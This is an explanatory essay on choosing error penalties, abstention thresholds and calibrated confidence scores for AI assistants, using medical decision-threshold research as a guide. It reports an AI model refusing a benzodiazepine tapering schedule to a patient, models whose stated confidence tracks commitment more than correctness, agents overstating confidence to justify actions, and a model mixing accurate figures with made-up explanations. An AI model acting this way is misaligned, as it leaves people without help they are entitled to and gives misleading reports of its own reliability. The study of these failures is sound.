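The formulas are simple, but someone has to supply a value for L. Doctors face the same problem, and research on tuberculosis shows how much the answers can differ. Tuberculosis tests miss some cases and are not available everywhere, so doctors often have to decide whether to treat without being sure of the diagnosis. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed five studies of how high the probability of tuberculosis must be before a doctor treats. In two of them, researchers asked health workers for an intuitive threshold, then calculated one from the harms of the disease and of the treatment.

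| | Rwanda (28 people) | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh (242 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive threshold | 52.5% | 25% |
| Calculated from participants' own estimates of harm | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The same, with cost and regret included | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Calculated from published figures | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The health workers' estimates of the individual harms led to roughly the same thresholds as the published estimates, so misjudged risks don't explain the gap. The gap appears when people combine the harms into a single threshold. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated disease. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold in Rwanda but not in the South Asian study, so regret is at best part of the explanation. An intuitive threshold of 25 percent implies that wrongly treating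 a healthy person is a third as bad as failing to treat an ill one, rather than about a thirtieth as bad, as a threshold of 2.9 percent implies.

Another approach is to infer the relative harm of each error from doctors' decisions. In one of the studies in the review, doctors in South Africa read descriptions of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, with the probability of tuberculosis varied at random, and decided whether to test, treat or do neither. From these decisions the researchers estimated the treatment threshold, which is the probability of tuberculosis above which doctors would treat if no further test were available. It was 79.6 percent for a stable patient in hospital and 3.4 percent for an unstable one. The formula L = t/(1 − t) converts each threshold into the harm of wrongly treating relative to the benefit of rightly treating. This ratio is about 110 times higher for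 the stable patient, although the disease and the drugs are the same. A single error penalty for everything a chatbot handles would ignore differences of this size.

Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, used the same method with 200 American and Swiss clinicians. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart that includes heart attacks, American doctors ruled out the condition without testing when its probability was below 3.8 percent and treated without testing above 76 percent. The Swiss figures were 0.7 and 58 percent. The difference between the lower thresholds could be due to chance (p = 0.107), but the difference between the upper ones is unlikely to be (p = 0.005). Swiss doctors would rule out influenza at probabilities up to 32 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for Americans. Ebell and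 colleagues suggest that differences between the two health systems may be responsible. If so, thresholds depend partly on where doctors work, and a company that sells one assistant in several countries can't assume that one pair of thresholds suits them all.

The same experiment would work for an AI assistant. A hospital could show its pharmacists a series of draft doses, each with a stated probability of being right, and ask whether they would release, check or discard each one. The hospital could then infer from their choices how bad they consider each error relative to the others, without asking them for a number.

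Groups can also weigh the two errors by discussion. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked seven groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, to list every harm of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among the harms. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold. If the staff of the dosing hospital gave 90 points to the harms of wrong doses and 10 to the harms of withholding correct ones, t would be 90 percent and L would be 9.

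The groups agreed fairly closely on one question and less on another. On whether to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, all four groups' final thresholds were between 50 and 53 percent, though one group had started at 61 percent and moved after a second round of weighing. On switching an HIV patient to second-line drugs, one group arrived at 24 percent and another at about 42 percent, again after a second round. In terms of L, the two HIV groups differed by a factor of just over two. The threshold also depended on the method. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, it was about 36 percent when students decided on individual patients instead of weighing harms. The participants found the thresholds acceptable, but they were students in a class and none had to act on the result.

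Businesses may prefer to count in dollars. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) assign a price to an error, a second of delay and an abstention, using medical diagnosis as an example. They take $500,000 as the average cost of a malpractice suit and assume that two-thirds of suits follow a real error. They estimate that doctors face one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and make one error per 100. An error then costs $500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000)/(1/100), or about $333. Elsewhere in the calculation, they give this figure as about $1,000.

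If we ignore delay and computing costs, the answer threshold in their scheme is 1 minus the ratio of the price of an abstention to the price of an error. An abstention costs $20 if a person then spends 20 minutes on the question at $60 an hour. The threshold is then 94 percent if an error costs $333 and 98 percent if it costs $1,000, so even rough prices give a usefully precise threshold.

The larger problem is that the estimate counts only what errors cost the defendant and leaves out the injuries of patients who never sue. On Zellinger and Thomson's figures, only about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. A company that used the estimate would release answers at a confidence that its users might find far too low.

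Legal risk can also push the other way. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, cites a survey in which 93 percent of 824 specialists in Pennsylvania said they practiced defensive medicine, such as ordering unneeded tests to avoid being sued. A developer that is blamed for wrong answers but not for missing ones has a similar reason to set L too high. *The Association between Medicolegal and Professional Concerns and Chest Pain Admission Rates* describes a way to separate legal motives from medical ones. The researchers asked emergency physicians who had just admitted a patient with a possible heart problem whether they would have done so if there were no legal risk. A team choosing L could similarly ask what threshold it would set if nobody could sue or complain.

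### What to do when nobody agrees on L

These estimates are so far apart that a reader could fairly object that nobody can state L and that formulas built on it give false precision. Kalai and colleagues accept part of this objection, writing that the usefulness of a response is "context specific and subjective". How much this matters depends on how far the thresholds move when L changes. The table shows the dosing assistant's thresholds for different values of L, with the check unchanged.

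| Error penalty L | Threshold without a check | Decline below | Answer unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 82.6% |
| 4.5 (half) | 81.8% | 39.3% | 96.3% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 54.1% | 98.2% |
| 18 (double) | 94.7% | 69.1% | 99.1% |
| 90 | 98.9% | 91.5% | 99.8% |

Suppose the hospital's staff agree that L is between 4.5 and 18. Without a check, they would disagree about whether to release or discard drafts scored between 82 and 95 percent. With the check, they would all agree to check drafts scored between 69 and 96 percent. They would still disagree about drafts scored between 39 and 69 percent or between 96 and 99 percent.

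These remaining disagreements matter less than their size suggests, because a wrong choice between checking and declining loses less than a wrong choice between answering and declining. Suppose the hospital assumes L = 9 and the true value is 18. Without the check, its worst mistake is to release drafts that are 90 percent likely to be correct, which loses 0.9 times the value of a correct answer on each draft. With the check, its worst mistake is to check drafts that are 54 percent likely to be correct when it should have declined, which loses 0.41 times that value. The team therefore doesn't need an exact value of L if its check is reasonably good.

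A tenfold error in L, however, can change what happens to a draft. A draft scored at 90 percent should go out unchecked if L is 0.9, go to the check if L is 9, and be discarded if L is 90. Disagreements of this size do occur. In the tuberculosis studies, the intuitive and calculated thresholds implied values for the errors that differed by factors of about ten to forty. The remedy is to find out what people disagree about. If one pharmacist is thinking of vitamins and another of insulin, they need two values of L instead of a compromise. Zellinger and Thomson recommend a table like the one above whenever costs are uncertain, and they find that the best choice of model often stays the same over a wide range of prices.

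Some teams set a limit instead of putting a price on each error. The 2021 survey describes systems that answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate below a maximum, and others that make as few errors as possible while withholding no more than a fixed share of answers. Limits are easier to explain to a manager. But if easier questions start coming in, the average error rate drops, and a system with a 2 percent limit can release drafts that it used to withhold. Those drafts are no more likely to be right than before, and a wrong dose does just as much harm. The limit therefore implies a price for errors that changes with the mix of questions, even though nobody decided to change it.

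### Declining has a price too

So far declining has been worth exactly zero. That suits an exam, where a blank answer scores nothing, but a nurse who gets no answer still has a patient waiting. If declining costs d, perhaps because of the delay, the system should answer when p − (1 − p)L is greater than −d, so the threshold becomes

t = (L − d)/(1 + L)

With L = 9, a penalty of d = 1 for not answering lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 percent. It also lowers both of the dosing assistant's thresholds, because a draft that fails the check leaves the nurse without an answer too. The lower threshold falls from 54 to 33 percent, but the upper one only from 98 to 97 percent. The main effect is that the assistant checks poor drafts it would otherwise have discarded.

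*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) suggests how harmful silence can be in medicine. The study used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and experts rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for following an AI system's recommendations, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test or treatment.

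The 37 percent overstates the harm done when an AI system declines to answer, because a doctor who gets no advice from a chatbot can still treat the patient or wait for the specialist. A patient at home may have fewer alternatives. Gringras wrote 60 clinical scenarios, most of them designed so that the usual cautious reply leaves someone in danger. In one, a person who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and has a family doctor who won't prescribe it. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave one when the same case came from a psychiatrist. The model had the information and refused on safety grounds, so this case is weak evidence of how often models decline because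 they are uncertain. But the patient is left without a schedule whatever the reason, and d should measure the harm that results.

Evaluations can easily miss the harm from declining to answer. Gringras scored harm from wrong statements and harm from omissions separately, using two AI graders. One followed a detailed protocol written by a physician and found some harm from omission in 551 responses. The other, simpler grader scored 87 percent of those responses zero for omission. Two physicians who used the simpler grader's rubric agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the problem to the rubric rather than the grader. A team that estimates d from scores like these will conclude that declining does no harm.

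The value of declining depends largely on where users go next. Suppose a user who gets no answer always consults another source, which is right with probability q, and a wrong answer from that source does the same harm as one from the model. Declining is then worth q − (1 − q)L, and the model should answer whenever p is greater than q. The error penalty L doesn't affect this threshold, because the user will act on one answer or the other. If a nurse would otherwise rely on a colleague's memory, which is right 70 percent of the time, even a draft with a 75 percent chance of being right is an improvement.

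If only some users do this, the threshold lies in between. Suppose 30 percent of them turn to a source that is right 60 percent of the time, and the rest safely do without an answer. With L = 9, each of the 30 percent loses 3 on average, so d is 0.9 and the threshold is 81 percent. The other source can also be better than the model. If every nurse who gets no answer phones a pharmacist who is right 98 percent of the time, and the call takes almost no time, declining has a positive value and the threshold rises from 90 to 98 percent. To choose between 81 and 98 percent, the hospital has to find out what its nurses do when the assistant declines to answer, which it can't learn by studying the model.

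## Choose a confidence score and check that it measures the chance of being right

The thresholds in the previous section are probabilities, so they work only if the score compared with them is close to the real chance that a draft is right. A laboratory with a new blood test similarly needs to know whether the test separates ill people from healthy ones, gives about the same reading when a sample is measured again, and gives readings that mean the same thing at another hospital. Several popular confidence scores fail at least one of these checks.

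Researchers usually measure how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores have an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the ranking. To measure calibration, or how closely the scores match the chance of being right, researchers group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error (ECE). An ECE of 0.20 means that the groups' average scores differ from their shares of correct answers by an average of 20 percentage points.

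### Five ways to compute a score

Suppose the hospital's dosing assistant has drafted the answer "40 mg". The simplest way to score the draft is to ask the model how likely it is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100. This stated confidence adds only a few words of output and works with any model. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), three small commercial models judged 2,100 points in students' math explanations and stated a confidence each time. With the majority view of three expert raters as the reference, the AUROC was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which used only three different confidence values across all 2,100 judgments. The way the question is asked can also affect stated confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 80 percent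 of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14 percent when it could answer in words.

Token probability provides a confidence score without asking the model a question. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so software can read off how probable the draft was. In a multiple-choice test, the software compares the probabilities of the option letters. For longer answers, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, which gives long answers low scores even when they are right. Averaging over the length helps, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the result as biased by length. The model also divides probability between phrasings such as "40 mg" and "forty milligrams", so a low score may only mean that there are several ways to phrase the answer. Where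 token probabilities are available, the score takes almost no extra computation. But Burleigh notes that Anthropic's programming interface does not provide them, and OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4.

P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows the model its own draft, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence score. This takes a second call to the model and still requires token probabilities. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), P(True) ranked the answers of Llama 3.2 1B hardly better than chance on one benchmark, scoring 52 out of 100, compared with 60 for stated probability. With only a billion parameters, the model may be too weak to judge its own answers. Teams can also use P(True) as a filter outside the model.

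Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, scored highest on that benchmark, at 77. The software generates several answers to the same question, groups those that imply each other, and calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If seven of ten answers are 40 mg, two are 20 mg and one is 4 mg, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, before counting the comparisons.

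Agreement between samples doesn't reveal an error when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions, sampling most models 20 times per question. On a scale where 100 percent means that every sample chose the same option, agreement averaged 94.9 percent for correct answers and 87.8 percent for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. About two-thirds of these dangerous errors had agreement of at least 80 percent. When the models received a report from a multi-step search of a radiology reference site, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 78.1 percent, but agreement on the dangerous errors also rose, to 93 percent.

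The fifth method is a probe, a small statistical model that predicts whether an answer is right from the language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A probe takes almost no compute to run, but a team must train a new one for each model. Training requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues predicted 58 percent of the variation in the token-probability score from activations just before the answer. But their probe for correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of token probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes other probes that predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. These avoid repeated sampling but presumably miss the same consistent mistakes as semantic entropy.

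### Recalibration does not improve the ranking

Kumaran and colleagues measured stated confidence and token probability on the same 1,000 questions, before and after recalibration, which adjusted both scores to match the accuracy observed on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

| Model | Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stated | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 |
| | Token probability | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
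| Gemma 3 27B | Stated | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 |
| | Token probability | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| DeepSeek 671B | Stated | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 |
| | Token probability | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | Stated | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 |
| | Token probability | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.703 |

After recalibration, GPT-4o's stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, like that of the hypothetical Model A in the first section. A team should therefore choose a score by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and fix its calibration afterwards. Published results don't always allow this, because many methods have been tested only for ranking or only for calibration. The overview in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists several token-probability methods as tested for ranking alone, and P(True) for calibration alone.

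### Recalibrating a score with fifty labelled answers

Suppose the veterinary clinic from earlier collects 50 of its chatbot's drafts, and a vet marks each one right or wrong. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Drafts | Correct | Share correct | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 55% |
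| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| 99% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% |

The clinic first groups the drafts by stated confidence and calculates the share correct in each group. That share becomes the group's new score, with one exception. Drafts at 80 percent did worse than drafts at 70 percent, probably by chance, so the clinic merges the two groups and gives both their combined rate, 11 out of 20. From then on, the software replaces the stated confidence with the new score before comparing it with the threshold. For example, a stated 90 percent becomes 70 percent. Statisticians call this method isotonic regression, and Kumaran and colleagues used it for stated confidence.

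The clinic's threshold was 75 percent, which means that one wrong answer cancels the value of three correct ones. With the raw scores, the chatbot would release 30 drafts, 21 right and 9 wrong, for a total value of 21 − 27 = −6. With the new scores, it would release only the top ten, 9 right and 1 wrong, for a total value of 9 − 3 = 6. The whole gain comes from recalibrating the scores, since the ranking hardly changes (the AUROC goes from 0.69 to 0.70 because of the merged groups).

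Because the clinic calculated the new scores from these 50 drafts, they are perfectly calibrated on them, and the clinic has to test the scores on more than 50 fresh drafts. If nine out of ten answers are correct, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent. With 90 out of 100, the range narrows to 83 to 94 percent.

Token probabilities allow a simpler correction, temperature scaling, which requires estimating only one number. The software divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and chooses the constant that gives the lowest calibration error on labelled questions. For GPT-4o the best constant was 4.1. On a question with two options, dividing by 4.1 lowers a probability of 99 percent to 75 percent.

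Agents' confidence scores need recalibration too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave scores well above the actual success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. The scores were still useful for ranking.

### Overconfidence depends on the task

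*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times to see whether their stated confidence repeats. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which used only three confidence values in Burleigh's test, did worst, at 0.367. GPT-5's scores tended to vary less between runs when it reasoned for longer.

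Token probabilities can change with details that should not matter. When Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions 20 times with the options in a different order, both its accuracy and its confidence shifted.

Differences between tasks are a bigger problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol a quiz about charts. Its stated confidence averaged 97.9 percent, and it got 97.1 percent right. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But Sánchez found that it was right only 83 percent of the time on questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, and 79 percent when the relevant documents were mixed in with others. A team that tested it only on charts and took 98 percent as its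 chance of being right would have trusted it too much on the documents.

The portrait study also suggests progress. Most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models in July were nearly calibrated. On text-labelling tasks, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a median ECE of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both were better calibrated than Jev (0.157), a specialized model that returns a probability with each decision. But *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than Jev and similar specialized models when detecting false statements in other models' output.

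Among the specialized models in that last study, the dataset explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15 percent. A vendor's calibration figures are therefore a poor substitute for labelled answers from the team's own users, and those answers also become outdated when the questions change.

### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

A model might report low confidence and still answer. In the experiment described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma 3 27B abstain more or less often by changing its internal confidence signal. To isolate the signal, they chose 25 questions on which the model clearly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which it hardly did, all answered correctly, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, on 500 other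 questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5 percent of these when confidence was lowered the most and 7 percent when it was raised the most, compared with about 28 percent without any change. The accuracy of its answers fell only from 59 to 54 percent as it answered more.

The researchers estimated that about 67 percent of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26 percent from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This split is less convincing than the effect itself because their measure of confidence included the probability that the model gave to the "abstain" option, which is very close to the behavior they wanted to explain.

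In another part of the study, the researchers told four models to abstain below a stated confidence threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it accurately. When its confidence was 80 percent, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 76 percent, close to the ideal of 80. At the same confidence, GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of 46 percent, so it withheld many answers it should have given.

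*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up, raises doubts about what stated confidence measures. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers, compared with 0.02 for token probability. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability, the remainder still predicted the decision but was almost unrelated to correctness. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

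Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. This can't fully explain every model's stated confidence, since Claude Haiku's tracked correctness well in Burleigh's test. But Kumaran's conclusion means that a team can't validate a score by checking that the model withholds its low-confidence answers. The team has to check that the score predicts which answers are wrong.

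Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less connection between confidence and behavior. They told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, from 0.1 to 100 times the value of a correct one, and let them answer or abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99 percent sure. The models still answered almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. The two groups tested different models, but their results are compatible, because a model may be able to follow an instruction to abstain below 80 percent even if it can't work out the right threshold from a penalty.

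Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale where declining every question scores 0, Gemini 3 Flash went from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5 nano from −0.69 to −0.004. All ten would still have done better by declining every question. The formula was right, but the confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85.

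### Conformal prediction returns a set of answers

Conformal prediction does not need a calibrated score. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90 percent. In the simplest version, a team takes labelled multiple-choice questions and records the probability the model gave each correct option. It then finds the value that 90 percent of these probabilities reach or exceed, with a small correction for sample size. Suppose this value is 15 percent. For a new question, the software returns every option with a probability of at least 15 percent. If the model gives the four options 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, the set contains the first two. The guarantee holds as long as the new questions are like the labelled ones.

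The size of the set can serve as a confidence score. A system might answer when the set contains one option and defer when it contains more. A list of two possible diagnoses may still be useful to a doctor, because it shows what the next test has to distinguish.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tried the method on about 2,000 medical exam questions, using 30 percent of each dataset to choose the cut-off and the rest for testing. They also made versions of the questions with the most important fact removed. On one dataset, removing that fact lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76 to 60 percent and increased the average size of its sets from 2.4 options to 3.3. The larger sets were a sign of the missing information, but GPT-4.1 never chose to abstain when the researchers added that as an explicit option.

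Human reviewers checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a model should abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models in this part of the study abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

The guarantee has two limits for abstention. First, a method can meet it by returning every option. When GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano had to reason step by step first, each model's sets averaged exactly 5.71 options, which appears to be every option on every question. Second, the 90 percent is an average over sets of all sizes. If half the sets contain one option and are right 82 percent of the time, and the larger sets are right 98 percent of the time, the average is 90 percent, but a system that releases only the single answers is wrong 18 percent of the time. A team that answers only when a set has one option therefore has to measure the accuracy of those sets separately.

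### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Prediction sets suit questions with a short list of possible answers. If a reply about a drug contains a dozen statements, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 78 percent. A system that scores the whole reply against a 90 percent threshold would withhold it, even though four such replies would contain only about one error on average.

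Alternatively, the system can split the reply into separate claims and score each one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists several methods of this kind. One way is to generate ten more replies to the same question and count how many support each claim. If nine support the statement about what the drug treats but only four support the maximum dose, the system can release the first claim, withhold the second, and tell the user it has done so. It can also set a higher penalty for errors about the dose than for errors about the drug's history. The computation adds up quickly, since checking twelve claims against ten extra replies takes 120 comparisons.

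A model can give the same made-up answer each time it is sampled, so Sánchez argues for "receipts" that link each claim to the document that supports it. One of his reasons is a case in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of figures with made-up explanations. A single confidence score for that answer could have been high because most of the numbers were right. This is only one incident, and his study doesn't test whether receipts would reduce errors.

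Withholding a claim can also make the rest of a reply dangerous. "Take 40 mg a day unless you have kidney disease" may be good advice, but it may harm a patient with kidney disease if the software removes the exception for scoring too low. The software should treat a recommendation and its exceptions as one claim, and release or withhold them together.

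## Draw the two cut-offs from labelled cases

A team with a calibrated score and an agreed weight for each type of error can calculate its cut-offs from the formulas. Medical laboratories rarely have both, since a measurement such as an enzyme level is not a probability, and doctors may never have agreed on how bad each error is. Laboratories usually do have test scores for a set of patients whose true condition they know. Several methods derive two cut-offs from such labelled cases, and a team can apply them to a few hundred AI answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

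### Three methods and one group of women

Landsheer compares three methods on blood tests from 209 women, 75 of whom were carriers of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Carriers tend to have more of the enzyme creatine kinase in their blood, but their levels overlap with those of non-carriers, and the test's AUROC is 0.87.

Two-graph ROC, or TG-ROC, is the most widely used of the three. The laboratory fixes sensitivity and specificity in advance, for example at 95 percent. It finds the level that 95 percent of carriers reach and makes it the lower cut-off, so only 5 percent of carriers get a false negative. It then finds the level that 95 percent of non-carriers stay below and makes it the upper cut-off, so only 5 percent of non-carriers get a false positive. Women between the two levels get neither result. The method needs no estimate of prevalence,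 but the 95 percent is not based on the disease or its treatment.

The grey zone method starts from how sure the doctor needs to be after the test. Landsheer works through an example from the original article, *A grey zone for quantitative diagnostic and screening tests*, about iron deficiency in a population where 10 percent of children have it. Missing a case can do serious harm, so at most 0.1 percent of children with a negative result should be deficient. Treating a healthy child has few side effects, so it is enough if 70 percent of positive results are right. Bayes' theorem turns these requirements into likelihood ratios, which give how many times as common a result must be in ill children as in healthy ones:

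positive result: (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 21

negative result: (0.001/0.999) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 0.009

To achieve both ratios, a test needs a sensitivity of about 99 percent and a specificity of about 95 percent. The laboratory then draws its two cut-offs as in TG-ROC. This blood test was not accurate enough, so 88 percent of the 210 children in the sample fell into the grey zone.

Landsheer's own method, the uncertain interval, starts at the score where the distributions for ill and healthy people cross, then marks off a band around it in which the test does little better than chance. For the muscular dystrophy data, Landsheer set the limit at 60 percent, meaning that if the laboratory had split the women inside the band at the crossing point, it would have classified only 60 percent of the carriers and 60 percent of the non-carriers correctly.

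| Method | What the laboratory fixes in advance | Women set aside | Women classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TG-ROC | Sensitivity and specificity of 95% | 53% | 42% |
| Grey zone | 95% of positive results right, 5% of negative results wrong | 42% | 51% |
| Uncertain interval | Sensitivity and specificity of 60% inside the band | 20% | 68% |

With a single cut-off, the test classifies 83 percent of the women correctly. All three methods reduce the errors, but they also set aside many women whom the single cut-off classified correctly. In Landsheer's table, accuracy among the women who still get a result is 89 percent for the first two methods and 85 percent for the third. The article's text and table give different figures for the grey zone, so these small differences are a poor basis for choosing a method. The methods differ much more in the share of women they set aside. A clinic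 can send half its patients for a second test if it has a good one, but otherwise it may prefer the narrow band.

The uncertain interval is the least suitable of the three methods for model answers. A score at the crossing point doesn't change the estimated chance of an error, so if 19 percent of a model's drafts are wrong, a draft with that score has an 81 percent chance of being right. A band around that point would set aside drafts with about an 81 percent chance of being right and release those with a somewhat higher chance, even if the error penalty required a threshold of 90 percent. The method removes the least informative scores, which is appropriate only when the threshold for acting is close to the base rate of correct drafts.

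### Why accuracy falls short of the value chosen in advance

Landsheer's laboratory used TG-ROC with targets of 95 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. Among the women who got a result, sensitivity was 93 percent and specificity was 86 percent. The shortfall comes from arithmetic that is easiest to follow with 100 women who have the condition and 100 who don't.

| | Below the lower cut-off | Between the cut-offs | Above the upper cut-off |
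|---|---|---|---|
| 100 carriers | 5 | 31 | 64 |
| 100 non-carriers | 30 | 65 | 5 |

Five non-carriers get a false positive, as planned. But 65 others get no result, so the five errors are now among 35 women instead of 100, and the specificity is 30/35. Fewer carriers fall in the middle range, so the sensitivity drops less, to 64/69. TG-ROC controls the number of errors per 100 women tested, so someone who reads the 95 percent as the accuracy of the reported results will trust them too much.

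The grey zone method has a similar gap. The laboratory's targets were for 95 percent of positive results to be right and 5 percent of negative results to be wrong, but Landsheer calculates that it got 90 and 7 percent. The Bayes calculation is based on a test that finds 91 percent of carriers, but many of those carriers score between the cut-offs and so don't get a positive result. False positives therefore make up a larger share of the positive results than the calculation predicts.

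Average accuracy above a cut-off can also be much higher than accuracy just above it. At the sample's prevalence of 36 percent, about 88 percent of the women above TG-ROC's upper cut-off are carriers. If the scores follow the bell curves that Landsheer fitted, a woman just above the cut-off has about a 55 percent chance of being a carrier. The average is higher because most of the others have much higher levels. Acting on a probability of 55 percent makes sense only if a false positive does little more harm than a true positive does good. A team that knows its error penalty should therefore check the accuracy of answers scored near the cut-off, as well as the accuracy of all answers above it.

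### Weak positives in infant HIV testing

A baby born to a mother with HIV carries the mother's antibodies for many months, so an antibody test can't show whether the baby is infected. Laboratories look for the virus's genetic material instead. A machine copies it until there is enough to detect, and the number of copying cycles this takes is called the cycle threshold. A high cycle threshold means the sample contained very little virus.

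For years, most laboratories testing infants for HIV reported any detected virus as a positive result. That worked well while infection was common. In South Africa, more than 20 percent of babies exposed to HIV had an early infection in 2004, but fewer than 2 percent did by 2015, because mothers and newborns were getting better drugs. Haeri Mazanderani and Sherman (2019), in *Evolving complexities of infant HIV diagnosis within Prevention of Mother-to-Child Transmission programs*, calculate that for a test with a specificity of 99.9 percent, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 98 percent when 5 percent of the babies tested are infected to 91 percent when 1 percent are. The same drugs lower the amount of virus in infected babies, so a weak signal could be a false positive or a real infection that treatment had partly suppressed.

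A baby with a false positive may take HIV drugs for life. Clinics are supposed to start treatment at once and confirm the result with a second sample, but in some African countries fewer than 10 percent of babies with a positive result got the second test (Vojnov, Penazzato and colleagues, *Implementing an Indeterminate Range for More Accurate Early Infant Diagnosis*, 2019). A baby with a false negative may go untreated, and without treatment half of the children infected around birth die by their second birthday (African Society for Laboratory Medicine, *Prevention of vertical transmission and improving infant diagnosis*, 2026).

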